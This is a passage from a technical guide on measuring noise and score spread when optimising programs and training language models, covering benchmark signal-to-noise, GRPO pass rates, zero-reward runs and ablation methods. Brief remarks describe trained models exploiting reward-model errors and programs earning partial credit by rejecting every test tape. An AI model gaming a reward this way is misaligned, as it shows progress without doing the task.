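If a search stores a lucky score, it can keep rejecting better candidates. Suppose the current champion has a true score of 50 but a recorded score of 59, and the search proposes a candidate with a true score of 55. When the candidate is scored once on 200 fresh items, it beats the recorded score only 13% of the time. If the search gives the champion a fresh score before each comparison, the candidate wins 84% of the time.

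If scores are normally distributed, a selected candidate's expected true advantage over the group average is its observed advantage multiplied by the reliability. At a reliability of 0.25, a winner that scores 8 points above average is probably about 2 points better than average. Animal breeders use the same calculation, with heritability as the reliability, to predict how much of the chosen parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

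Mitra and Mahmud's results show a gap of this kind. Over 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 points on test items the optimizer never saw. Luck explains only part of the gap. In nine of those runs the optimizer chose the prompt with the best validation score, but in all of them it also read the validation results while rewriting the prompt, so it could fit its instructions to those items.

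### Signal and noise in benchmarks for language models

If the candidates are training methods or data sets, a true repeat means training a model again from the beginning. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper measure. They trained ten models of a billion parameters that differed only in their random starting weights, and ten more that differed only in the order of the training data. Then they compared the resulting noise with how much a single model's score varies over its last few checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. Across benchmarks, the checkpoint variation accounted for 82% of the differences in noise from starting weights and 86% of those from data order. It needs no extra training, so they adopted it as their measure:

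noise = standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores / their mean

signal = (highest model's score − lowest model's score) / mean score

The signal comes from a set of models trained with similar amounts of computation, and the signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise.

Heineman and colleagues tested whether the ratio predicts how reliably small models can guide the choice of training data for large ones. Developers often compare two data sets by training a small model on each, then train the large model on the data set that gave the better result. The researchers had models of several sizes for each of 25 data sets. For every pair of data sets, they checked whether the small models ranked the two in the same order as the billion-parameter models. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs on which the rankings agreed, and guessing would give 50%.

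The ratio of signal to noise accounted for 62.6% of the variation in decision accuracy across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise alone tracked it. That figure may be slightly too high, because Heineman and colleagues compared about 20 measures of spread and chose the one with the highest correlation. However, they report that many of the others gave similar results.

The ratio compares a range with a standard deviation, so it isn't on the same scale as reliability. If 25 models differed only by normally distributed noise, the gap between the highest and lowest would average 3.9 standard deviations, so noise alone would produce a ratio of about 4. Among the billion-parameter models, right-or-wrong scoring had a ratio of 1.2 on GSM8K and 1.9 on Minerva MATH, two mathematics benchmarks. Decision accuracy was 46% and 51%, no better than guessing.

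The most helpful intervention was changing the metric. Heineman and colleagues measured how much probability the model assigned to the correct answer, in bits per byte of text, instead of marking answers right or wrong. Even when a small model never solves a problem, the probability it assigns to the correct solution can still vary.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
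|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

Decision accuracy rose on 90% of the 30 benchmarks, but it is computed with the same metric for the small models and the large ones. The gain therefore means that small models' results predict the large models' bits per byte, but not necessarily which large model will solve more problems.

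Another intervention was to drop the noisy parts of a benchmark. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, has 57 subjects, and using only the 16 with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On AutoBencher, a set of questions written by a language model, keeping only six topics raised it by 5 points. Enlarging a test can therefore make it less useful if the extra items add more noise than signal. Heineman and colleagues also suggest that a low ratio may indicate bad questions, because 10 of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about seven would be expected by chance.

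Finally, they averaged each model's score over its last checkpoints instead of using only the final one. This raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%, while accuracy on most individual benchmarks changed by about a point or less. It also improved predictions made by fitting a curve to the scores of small models and extrapolating to a large one. The error in predicting the 30-benchmark average of a 13-billion-parameter model fell from 1.03% to 0.86%. Prediction errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the large model's own score was noisy, and this noise accounted for 43% of the variation in those errors.

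Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI used the ratio to choose the benchmarks that guided their decisions in developing Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They calculated the noise from the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model and the signal from ten outside models trained with about the same amount of compute. They removed BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models tended to switch between favouring the more common answer and favouring the rarer one. They kept CruxEval, which asks a model to predict a program's input or output, but reported it separately because its noise would have dominated the programming average. They also replaced 1,000-item samples with the full test sets where these were available.

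### A rule for accepting a difference

After scoring two versions several times, a designer still has to decide whether the difference between them is more than noise. Grynets and colleagues use a rule with three verdicts. They first calculate the range of each version's scores (highest minus lowest). If the difference between the two average scores is larger than the sum of the two ranges, the verdict is "effect". If it is smaller, but a Welch test, a standard comparison of two averages, gives a p-value below 0.05, the verdict is "suggestive". Otherwise, the verdict is "no result". They label versions with only one run each "unreplicated" and give no verdict.

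Under this rule, they discarded an apparent gain of 18.7 percentage points because the spread across repeats was 20.3 points, but kept a gain of 17.4 points on another metric, where the spread was 12.3. In another case, the same comparison gave +23.3 points on one run and −9.3 on the next.

They then simulated the rule with normally distributed noise, using 40,000 trials for each setting. Detectable differences are those the test finds 80% of the time, measured in standard deviations of a single run.

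| Repeats per version | False alarms, range rule | False alarms, Welch test | Detectable difference, range rule | Detectable difference, Welch test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 4.65 | 3.51 |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 4.4% | 5.78 | 2.09 |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 4.7% | 7.17 | 1.32 |

The range rule becomes less sensitive as the designer collects more data, because the range of a sample grows with its size. With ten repeats and a true difference of three standard deviations, the Welch test found the difference practically every time, while the range rule found it 0.2% of the time. Grynets and colleagues don't let a "suggestive" verdict justify a change, so they would nearly always pass up an improvement of that size.

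Such a strict rule makes more sense in a search than in a single comparison. If 100 candidates are all exactly as good as the current one, a Welch test with five repeats will flag about four of them as different, and about two of those will look like improvements. The range rule will flag almost none. With many repeats, however, it is better to keep the Welch test and divide its significance threshold by the number of comparisons.

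Small differences also reversed easily in the simulation. With five repeats per version and a true difference of half a standard deviation, two complete replications gave opposite rankings of the versions 33.7% of the time. This fell to 10.6% at one standard deviation and 0.16% at two. A single threshold also doesn't suit every metric. One that almost never gave false alarms on one metric gave them in 11.5% of trials on a metric with twice the noise.

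### Rank changes during an evolutionary search

Evolutionary computation has a check that takes less computation and can run during the search. Many evolutionary methods use only the ranking of the candidates. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), for example, draws a population of candidates around a central point, ranks them by score, and moves the centre towards the better-ranked ones. Noise that doesn't change the ranking has no effect on this search.

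Hansen and colleagues (2009), in *A Method for Handling Uncertainty in Evolutionary Optimization*, used this fact to measure noise. As *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise* (2024) describes it, the search scores every candidate, scores a random subset again, reorders the population with the new scores, and adds up how far candidates moved in the ranking. If the total is too large, the search evaluates each candidate more times from then on. The check needs only a few extra evaluations and works for any distribution of noise.

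The judge's two readings of the spelling programs are an example of a bad result. The judge ranked the programs B, D, E, A, C on the first reading and E, A, C, D, B on the second. Program B fell four places and each of the others moved two, for a total of 12, the largest possible with five candidates. Shuffling them at random would give 8 on average.

A search that finds too many rank changes can score each candidate more often or enlarge the population. *Black-Box Data-efficient Policy Search for Robotics* (2017) explains that a larger population helps because CMA-ES evaluates many similar candidates around its centre and combines the best of them, so their errors partly cancel, much as they would if it had scored one candidate repeatedly. For its robots, the paper instead uses a wider spread of candidates when the ranking is uncertain, which increases the true differences between them without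 changing the noise.

If the search keeps only the best candidate, it gets none of this averaging, so there is more reason to score each candidate repeatedly. Suppose the search can run 100 evaluations, the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, as on a 200-item test.

| Candidates | Scores per candidate | Expected true advantage of the winner |
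|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 50 | 2 | 2.8 points |
| 25 | 4 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 points |

Scoring each candidate four times is the best of these choices, but only slightly better than scoring each once. With a noise of 1 point instead of 3.5, scoring 100 candidates once would be better than scoring 50 twice. For this budget, scoring twice becomes better than scoring once when the reliability of a single score falls below about 0.6. If proposing a candidate takes more time or compute than scoring it, as when a language model has to write a long program, repeated scoring is worthwhile even when single scores are somewhat more reliable than that.

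Candidates don't all need the same number of repeat evaluations, and a poor one rarely needs a second. *Well Placement Optimization under Uncertainty with CMA-ES Using the Neighborhood* (2012) reviews earlier rules that give more evaluations to later generations or to candidates whose scores vary most, or that assign evaluations according to each candidate's chance of being among the best.

*Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (2026) points out that two remedies for noise, larger populations and repeated scoring of every candidate, both use up the evaluation budget. It also notes that methods that adjust the population size may be unreliable when noise is multiplicative, meaning it grows with the score. RA-CMA-ES, a CMA-ES variant that avoids relying on population size, splits the repeated scores into two halves and calculates from each half where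 the search should move next. If the two directions agree poorly, it adds repeats.

### Whether the search can average the noise away

Much of this measuring may be unnecessary, because searches routinely work with noisy scores. Reinforcement learning adds up small updates from thousands of attempts, and an evolution strategy averages over its population. If the errors are independent and favour no kind of candidate, they cancel in the long run, and the designer can calculate how many evaluations that takes.

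When candidates are selected by score, noise multiplies the expected true gain in each round by the square root of the score's reliability. At a reliability of 0.25, the search makes half as much progress per round as it would without noise, so it needs roughly twice as many rounds to reach the same point if the reliability stays constant.

If a pass-or-fail judge changes a share d of its verdicts on a second reading, detecting a given difference takes 1 / (1 − 2d) times as many attempts as it would with a perfectly steady judge. This assumes that the changes are random and equally likely in both directions, and that about half of the attempts pass. For the judge that changed 16.2% of its verdicts, that is about 1.5 times as many attempts, which many designers would accept. At 40% it would be five times as many, and at 50% the verdicts would carry no information.

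The assumption that verdicts change at random may be too optimistic, because a judge is more likely to change its verdict on close calls than on obvious passes and failures. If all the changed verdicts came from items that the judge in effect decided by coin toss, those items would make up about 32% of the total, and repeating the ratings would never reveal a difference between two candidates that differed only on those items. A designer can check this by having the judge rate a few dozen items several times each and seeing whether the changes are concentrated on the same items.

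Even with well-behaved noise, a search can narrow too early around a candidate that scored well by luck. In *Uncertainty Handling in Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, Glasmachers and Igel used CMA-ES to tune the settings of classifiers, with a score that varied with how they split the data. The version that measured the score's uncertainty avoided narrowing too early and found more accurate classifiers than versions that didn't measure it. Repeated scoring can't reveal an error that is the same every time, such as a verifier always passing a certain kind of wrong answer.

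## Measuring the spread of scores where the search starts

A search can use only the real differences between its candidates, and the size of those differences determines how fast it improves. A designer can measure them beforehand by generating the first round of candidates, such as fifty edits of the starting program or sixteen answers to each of a hundred prompts, and computing the variance of their scores. Scoring each candidate several times shows how much of that variance is noise.

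The candidates have to come from the search itself, at the settings it will use. A hand-picked set of good and bad programs may have a wide spread of scores even if fifty edits of one program all score the same. In reinforcement learning, the designer should compute the variance within each prompt and then average over prompts. If every answer to one prompt scores 90 and every answer to another scores 10, the scores vary a lot overall, but neither prompt gives GRPO a learning signal, because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt.

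### What one round of selection gains

Suppose four spelling programs correct 20, 40, 60 and 80 of the 100 test words. Their mean is 50 and their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 500. In the simplest kind of evolutionary search, each program gets copies in proportion to its score, so out of 100 copies the four get 10, 20, 30 and 40. The mean score of the copies is 60, a gain of 10. In general,

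gain in mean score = variance / mean

which here is 500 / 50. Four programs that correct 48, 49, 51 and 52 words also have a mean of 50, but their variance is 2.5, so the gain is only 0.05. The search would improve 200 times more slowly.

Because the formula divides by the mean, adding 1,000 points to every score reduces the gain from 10 to about 0.5. The variance stays at 500, but the mean rises to 1,050. Adding a constant to every score doesn't cause this problem in GRPO.

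The formula is a special case of the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait of a candidate, w is its number of copies divided by the average number, and Δz is the difference between the copies and their parent. *Price's equation made clear* explains the first term, selection, as the change caused by some candidates becoming more frequent, and the second, transmission, as everything else. If z is the score and w is the score divided by the mean score, the covariance is the variance divided by the mean, or 10 in the example. If each copy corrects four words fewer than its parent because random edits usually break something, the transmission term is −4 and the mean rises by only 6.

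Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for reinforcement learning. The population is every answer the model could give, and w is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. They tested the equation on an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, small enough to compute both sides exactly, and it reproduced the course of training. Since z can be any trait, the equation also covers unrewarded traits that spread alongside rewarded ones. If no candidate has a trait, its covariance with w is zero, so selection can't increase it, however much the evaluator would reward it.

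The calculation that animal breeders use, mentioned earlier, is a shorter version:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the mean score of the chosen parents, weighted by their number of copies, minus the mean score of the whole population. In the example it is 60 − 50 = 10. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* points out that this equals Price's covariance. Heritability, which corresponds to reliability here, is the share of the variance that comes from differences the offspring inherit. If half of the variance among the four programs were luck, heritability would be 0.5, and exact copies of the chosen parents would average 55 on a fresh test, not 60.

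Other selection methods also depend on spread, but less steeply. If the search keeps the best two programs and copies them equally, the selection differential is 20 for the first four programs and 1.5 for the second four, so the narrow set improves about 13 times more slowly instead of 200 times. This is because keeping a fixed share of the candidates gives a gain proportional to the standard deviation, while copying in proportion to score gives a gain proportional to the variance.

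### Accurate rewards with too little spread

Razin and colleagues, whose proof that an accurate reward model can give a nearly flat objective came up earlier, also worked out how much the flatness costs. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the answers a language model gives to a prompt. An equivalent formula makes its meaning clearer:

reward variance = ½ × average of (reward of y − reward of y′)²

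where y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the model. Answers that the model almost never gives contribute almost nothing, however extreme their rewards.

Their main theorem concerns the time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount:

time ≥ constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the maximum length of an answer, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and some properties of the model. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This is a lower bound, so training could take much longer. The bound holds whether the designer measures improvement in the reward used for training or in the true quality that reward is meant to capture.

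The gradient shrinks along with the variance of the scores. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient doesn't grow quickly once training starts, and the model stays on the flat part of the objective for a long time.

An accurate reward model can still give scores that are close together, because accuracy depends only on how it ranks the answers. Scores of 48, 49, 51 and 52 rank four answers the same way as 20, 40, 60 and 80. A reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can still train a model quickly if it gives one good answer a much higher reward than all the others and the model being trained already gives that answer reasonably often.

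To test this, the researchers used a strong existing reward model as the "ground truth" and trained five weaker ones on its preferences. The five differed in how many of their training examples were answers from Pythia-2.8B, the language model they would later be used to train. A sixth reward kept the ground truth's ranking but moved its scores closer together. All the rewards were on a common scale.

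| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the weaker reward models worked better than the ground truth. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy on the model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in true quality. The average of variance and accuracy predicted that gain best, with a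 correlation of 0.94. The study used only a handful of reward models, including one deliberately made accurate but low in variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

The advantage of a high-variance reward is also temporary. In long enough training runs, true quality levelled off sooner with a weaker reward model, and it could fall as the model being trained learned to exploit the reward's errors.

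A reward model can give a useful spread of scores for one language model and be flat for another. The proof uses two reward models, one that singles out answer P and one that singles out answer Q, where both answers are good. For a language model that sometimes gives P and practically never gives Q, the first reward model has a useful spread and the second is flat. The reverse is true for a language model that sometimes gives Q and practically never gives P.

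Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and language models of up to 3 billion. Which reward model gave the best results depended on the language model. RM-Gemma-2B had the widest spread of scores for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match.

Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes their variance a hundred times larger, but it doesn't really fix low variance because it amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient by the same factor as the gradient itself. In preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the trends. Since scale alone can change the variance, rewards need to be on a common scale before anyone compares their variances.

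GRPO already rescales every group, so for graded scores the danger in a narrow spread is mostly that noise takes up more of it.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

When the evaluator only passes or fails an attempt, the pass rate p determines the spread. The variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. At p = 0.02 it is 0.0196, about thirteen times smaller.

GRPO also needs at least one pass and one failure in the same group. A group of G attempts all pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

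chance that a group carries a signal = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With G = 8 and p = 0.02, the chance that all eight fail is 0.98⁸ = 0.851, and the chance that all eight pass is negligible, so about 15% of groups give a signal. With p = 0.5, the chance that all eight fail is 1 in 256, as is the chance that all eight pass, so about 99% of groups give a signal.

| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
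| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The table also works for easy tasks, because a pass rate of 98% gives the same figures as 2%. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the 83% figure to define the range of pass rates, from 20% to 80%, in which GRPO reliably gets a signal.

A larger group is more likely to contain a success, but the success rate per attempt stays the same. At a pass rate of 2%, 64 attempts produce 1.28 passes on average, whether they are split into one group of 64 or eight groups of 8.

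A group of attempts with differing rewards can still produce a small update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if k of G attempts pass, GRPO's update for that prompt points from the wrong answers towards the right ones and is scaled by √(k(G − k)) / G, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With eight attempts, this factor is 0.5 when four pass and 0.33 when one passes, so a single success gives two-thirds of the largest possible factor. The proof does not cover the limits and penalties that full GRPO adds to each update.

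They use this to calculate how large a group has to be. For a prompt with a pass rate of 50%, a group of 11 attempts gives 95% of the average update that a very large group would. For a prompt with a pass rate of 5%, reaching 95% takes 69 attempts, and a group of eight gives only 54%.

Bay and Yearick then applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with published pass rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B, based on 64 attempts per problem. They expect 44% of groups to give no signal at a group size of 8, 32% at 16, and 17% at 64. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and passed all 64 on 7.2%. They treat this combined 11.2% as giving no signal at any group size, although 64 attempts can't show that a pass rate is exactly 0 or 1.

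### What zero passes establish

If a task has a pass rate of p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If all n attempts do fail, setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the pass rate. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

| Attempts, all failed | Pass rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
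| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Eight failures therefore provide very little information about a task, and some of the Big-Math problems with 64 failures could still have pass rates of a few percent. The rule holds only for independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to a model that gives the same answer every time.

Pooling attempts at different tasks only helps estimate the average pass rate across those tasks. If a model fails all eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, 800 attempts in total, its average pass rate is below about 0.4%, but one of those tasks could still have a pass rate of 20%.

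Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training language models, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far too hard for the model, so every attempt in every group failed. Verma now checks that early groups contain both passes and failures before trusting a run, and decides in advance to stop if the first probe produces neither a reward nor a mixed group.

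Such a rule has to count successes properly, because a run can look as if it has failed while the model is still learning. When Verma's team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics, 70% of the steps showed zero reward, and the team decided to stop the run. But the model was learning steadily from the other 30%. Verma recommends logging the share of groups with no variance in reward, with separate figures for groups where every attempt passed and groups where every attempt failed, since the average reward doesn't show either.

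A reward of zero can also come from the test setup. In another of Verma's runs, the task was an arithmetic puzzle and the limit on answer length was 256 tokens. Every attempt hit the limit before reaching an answer, so none could score. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% were cut off, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3. Reading a few failed attempts would reveal this kind of problem before anyone changes the task.

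### Choosing tasks by their spread

A designer who knows the pass rates can choose tasks whose scores have a useful spread. Foster and Foerster (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, call p(1 − p) the learnability of a question, where p is the model's pass rate on it. The first factor reflects how often the model produces a success to reinforce, and the second is how much room it has to improve.

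At every training step, they drew 256 questions at random, had the model attempt each one eight times, and trained on the 64 with the highest learnability. They compared this with training on randomly chosen questions from the mathematics datasets MATH and GSM8K, using the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and VinePPO. At the start of training, the model failed every attempt on nearly half of the randomly chosen MATH questions, and average learnability was 0.07 out of a possible 0.25.

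Choosing questions by learnability reached the same test accuracy in about a quarter of the training steps. It also helped slightly on questions from other sources. In the runs trained on MATH, it raised accuracy on a set of college-level questions from 25.4% to 26.4% with PPO and from 26.9% to 28.8% with VinePPO.

The extra attempts take time. With PPO, the model had to generate four times as many answers, but generating them was much faster than updating the model, so the researchers estimate that each step took only about 27% longer. A run with a quarter of the steps would take about a third of the time. VinePPO already generates hundreds of answers per question, and the extra ones added 4% to 8%.

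A question's spread of scores changes as the model improves, so the measurements soon go out of date. When Foster and Foerster chose new questions only every 50 steps, the model got nearly 90% of the chosen GSM8K questions right, but its accuracy on the others didn't improve. They got the best results by choosing again at every step. This also gives another chance to questions the model failed by bad luck, since a model with a 10% pass rate on a question will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time.

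People who build training tasks accept lower pass rates than this method favours. For the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that supply them with tasks. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

Those two standards differ. A task with a 2% pass rate has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and a 92% chance in 128. But a single success in 128 attempts is compatible with any pass rate from about 0.02% to 4%. And at 2%, a training run with groups of eight would get a signal from only 15% of the groups.

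The low minimum makes more sense for a collection of tasks with different pass rates. One interviewee suggested including some at 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, because the hardest become learnable as the model improves on the easier ones. A task might be removed once its pass rate reaches about 70%. A task at 0% might be impossible, so one founder wanted evidence that a person had solved it without seeing the answer.

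### When every first candidate scores zero

Researchers in evolutionary robotics, who evolve control programs for robots, have long used the term "bootstrap problem" for the extreme case, in which every candidate in the first generation scores zero. Suppose the score is the number of objects a robot carries back to its base. Randomly generated controllers mostly drive in circles or into walls, and none brings anything back. A controller that stops beside an object scores the same as one that never moves. The covariance in the Price equation is zero, so the population changes only at random until some controller happens to do the whole task.

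Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, reproduced this situation with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph, which had ten branches of ten nodes each, to a given end point. It never succeeded, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

Three more elaborate methods also failed. One credits each step of an answer by how much that step changes the chance of success. It estimates that chance by having the model finish the answer several times, so if the model never succeeds, every estimate is zero. Another rewards at least one success among several attempts, to encourage variety. This method was unstable, and the model ended up repeating the same characters. All the methods worked on a smaller graph, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

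In the third method, a different model, called a prover, finishes the partial answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could solve the hard task 65% and 85% of the time, and 50% to 60% of the steps then received a nonzero score. The scores now varied, but the trained model still never solved the task, and its answers often degenerated into repetition. The researchers suspect the provers were too unlike the model being trained. A step that helps a strong prover may be no use to a model that can't complete the remaining steps.

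Adding easier tasks did work. Trained on equal numbers of the original graphs and graphs with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve both with the ordinary algorithm and pass-or-fail reward.

A model trained on easier tasks may learn something that works only on them. When the easier graphs had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up a single connection. In both cases the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the tasks and none of the hard half. The designer should therefore track the hard tasks separately. Mixing all the sizes also worked, which is useful when nobody knows in advance which easier tasks will help.

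Difficulty alone doesn't identify which tasks are useful for practice. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a model had to solve puzzles by writing a program, in a language invented for the study, that accepts tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. The model nearly mastered these puzzles after practising on a related family of pattern-matching puzzles, but not after practising on an equally difficult family that treated the colours as binary digits.

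The second repair is to give partial credit. Sun and colleagues' model had solved none of the colour-sequence puzzles in 128 attempts at each one, so they rewarded it for the share of test cases its program passed. The reward rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. But when they used this training as a warm-up and then switched to the pass-or-fail reward, the share of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then climbed to nearly 100%.

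Each of those 450 steps included 768 attempts, so even a pass rate of 0.1% would produce about three successes every four steps. That is enough to distinguish the run from one with no successes, even though the 450 steps would look like failure on most charts.

The warm-up didn't work on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little but the number of complete solutions stayed at zero. A graded reward also gives the search more ways to raise its score without solving the task, as Verma warns. If a puzzle's tests include tapes to accept and tapes to reject, a program that rejects everything gets credit for every tape it should reject. Scoring null candidates like this one under the new reward shows how much credit they earn.

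The third repair is to start from demonstrations. A designer can train a language model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins, or put a working program into the first generation of an evolutionary search. Either can raise the starting score above zero but can also narrow the spread of scores. If a population consists of copies of one good program, the variance of its scores is zero until mutation changes some of them.

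*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) links too much training on demonstrations to a similar loss of variety in a language model's answers, and reports that at the worst point 85% of GRPO groups had no gradient. Verma adds that a model can get better at predicting the next token of a demonstration and still produce garbage when it writes a whole answer itself. The measurements to repeat after this training are therefore the pass rate on the model's own answers and the share of mixed groups.

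The last repair, potential-based shaping, gives small rewards along the way without changing which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that estimates how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding this term leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

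For a robot that has to reach a goal, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, the robot gains a point for each metre it moves closer and loses a point for each metre it moves away, so driving in a circle earns a total of zero. If the designer rewarded approaching but didn't penalize retreating, the robot could collect points forever by going back and forth.

The guarantee covers only which policy is optimal, so a bad potential can still slow learning. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal would reward entering the dead ends and penalize the detour around them.

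Shaping also does nothing for a search that scores only complete attempts. When the extra rewards are added up with γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the potential of the final state minus that of the first. The guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end of an attempt, so every attempt from the same start gets the same constant added to its total. GRPO subtracts that constant out, and adding it doesn't change how candidates rank. Shaping therefore helps only algorithms that learn from the reward at each step. If the designer lets the final potential vary, complete attempts get different scores, but the extra reward is then ordinary partial credit, without the guarantee.

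## Varying the candidate and the evaluator one part at a time

A designer can use two kinds of sweep to find out which differences between candidates cause the spread of scores at the starting point. In a candidate sweep, the designer changes or removes parts of a program, prompt or answer while keeping the evaluator fixed, to see whether the score changes. In an evaluator sweep, the designer changes or removes terms, weights, thresholds or test items while keeping the candidates fixed, to see whether their ranking changes. The evaluator sweep often needs no new runs, because the designer can recalculate the scores if they saved each candidate's result on every term and item.

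### Changing parts of the candidate

The simplest sweep starts from one candidate and changes each of its k parts in turn, restoring each part before changing the next. It takes k + 1 evaluations. When the changes are removals, people usually call it an ablation study.

Changing one part at a time can miss changes that only help together. Suppose program B corrects 20 of the 100 misspelt words, and the programmer is considering a larger dictionary and a wider search that also tries words two letters away. The next 40 test words are rare words with two wrong letters, so the program needs both changes to correct them.

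| | Narrow search | Wide search |
|---|---|---|
| Small dictionary | 20 | 20 |
| Large dictionary | 20 | 60 |

Adding either part alone to B appears to have no effect. Removing either one from the complete program lowers the score by 40 points, so the two seem to be worth 80 points together, although they add only 40.

Max Morris published a method in 1991 that repeats the one-at-a-time sweep from different random starting settings. The elementary effect of part i is

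effect of part i = (score after changing part i − score before) / size of the change

Each sweep takes k + 1 evaluations and gives one effect per part, so r sweeps take r(k + 1). For each part, the designer then computes the mean of the absolute effects, which shows how much the part matters, and the standard deviation of the effects, which is large if the effect depends on the other parts or on the starting value. In the example, the larger dictionary has an effect of 0 with the narrow search and 40 with the wide one, so the mean and standard deviation are both 20.

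Noise also produces apparent effects. If each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, as on a 200-item test, a part that does nothing will still have a mean absolute effect of about 4 points. The size of the effect from noise alone can be measured by scoring a dummy part, such as a code comment, on fresh test items like the other parts.

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the score when all the parts vary independently:

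first-order index = variance of the average score at each setting of the part / total variance

total index = average variance left when every other part is fixed / total variance

The four scores in the table have a variance of 300. The average score is 20 with the small dictionary and 40 with the large one. These two averages have a variance of 100, so the dictionary's first-order index is 100/300, or 1/3. Changing the dictionary produces no variance with the narrow search and a variance of 400 with the wide search. The average of these two variances is 200, so the dictionary's total index is 200/300, or 2/3. The difference between the two indices is the share of the variance due to the interaction between the dictionary and the search.

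A part can have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. This happens if the program scores 60 when two of its modules use the same text encoding and 20 when they don't, because neither encoding is better on average. The total index is therefore the one to check before discarding a part.

| Method | Evaluations | For 10 on-or-off parts |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | k + 1 | 11 |
| Morris, 10 sweeps | 10(k + 1) | 110 |
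| Every combination | 2^k | 1,024 |
| Sobol, 1,000 base samples | 1,000(k + 2) | 12,000 |

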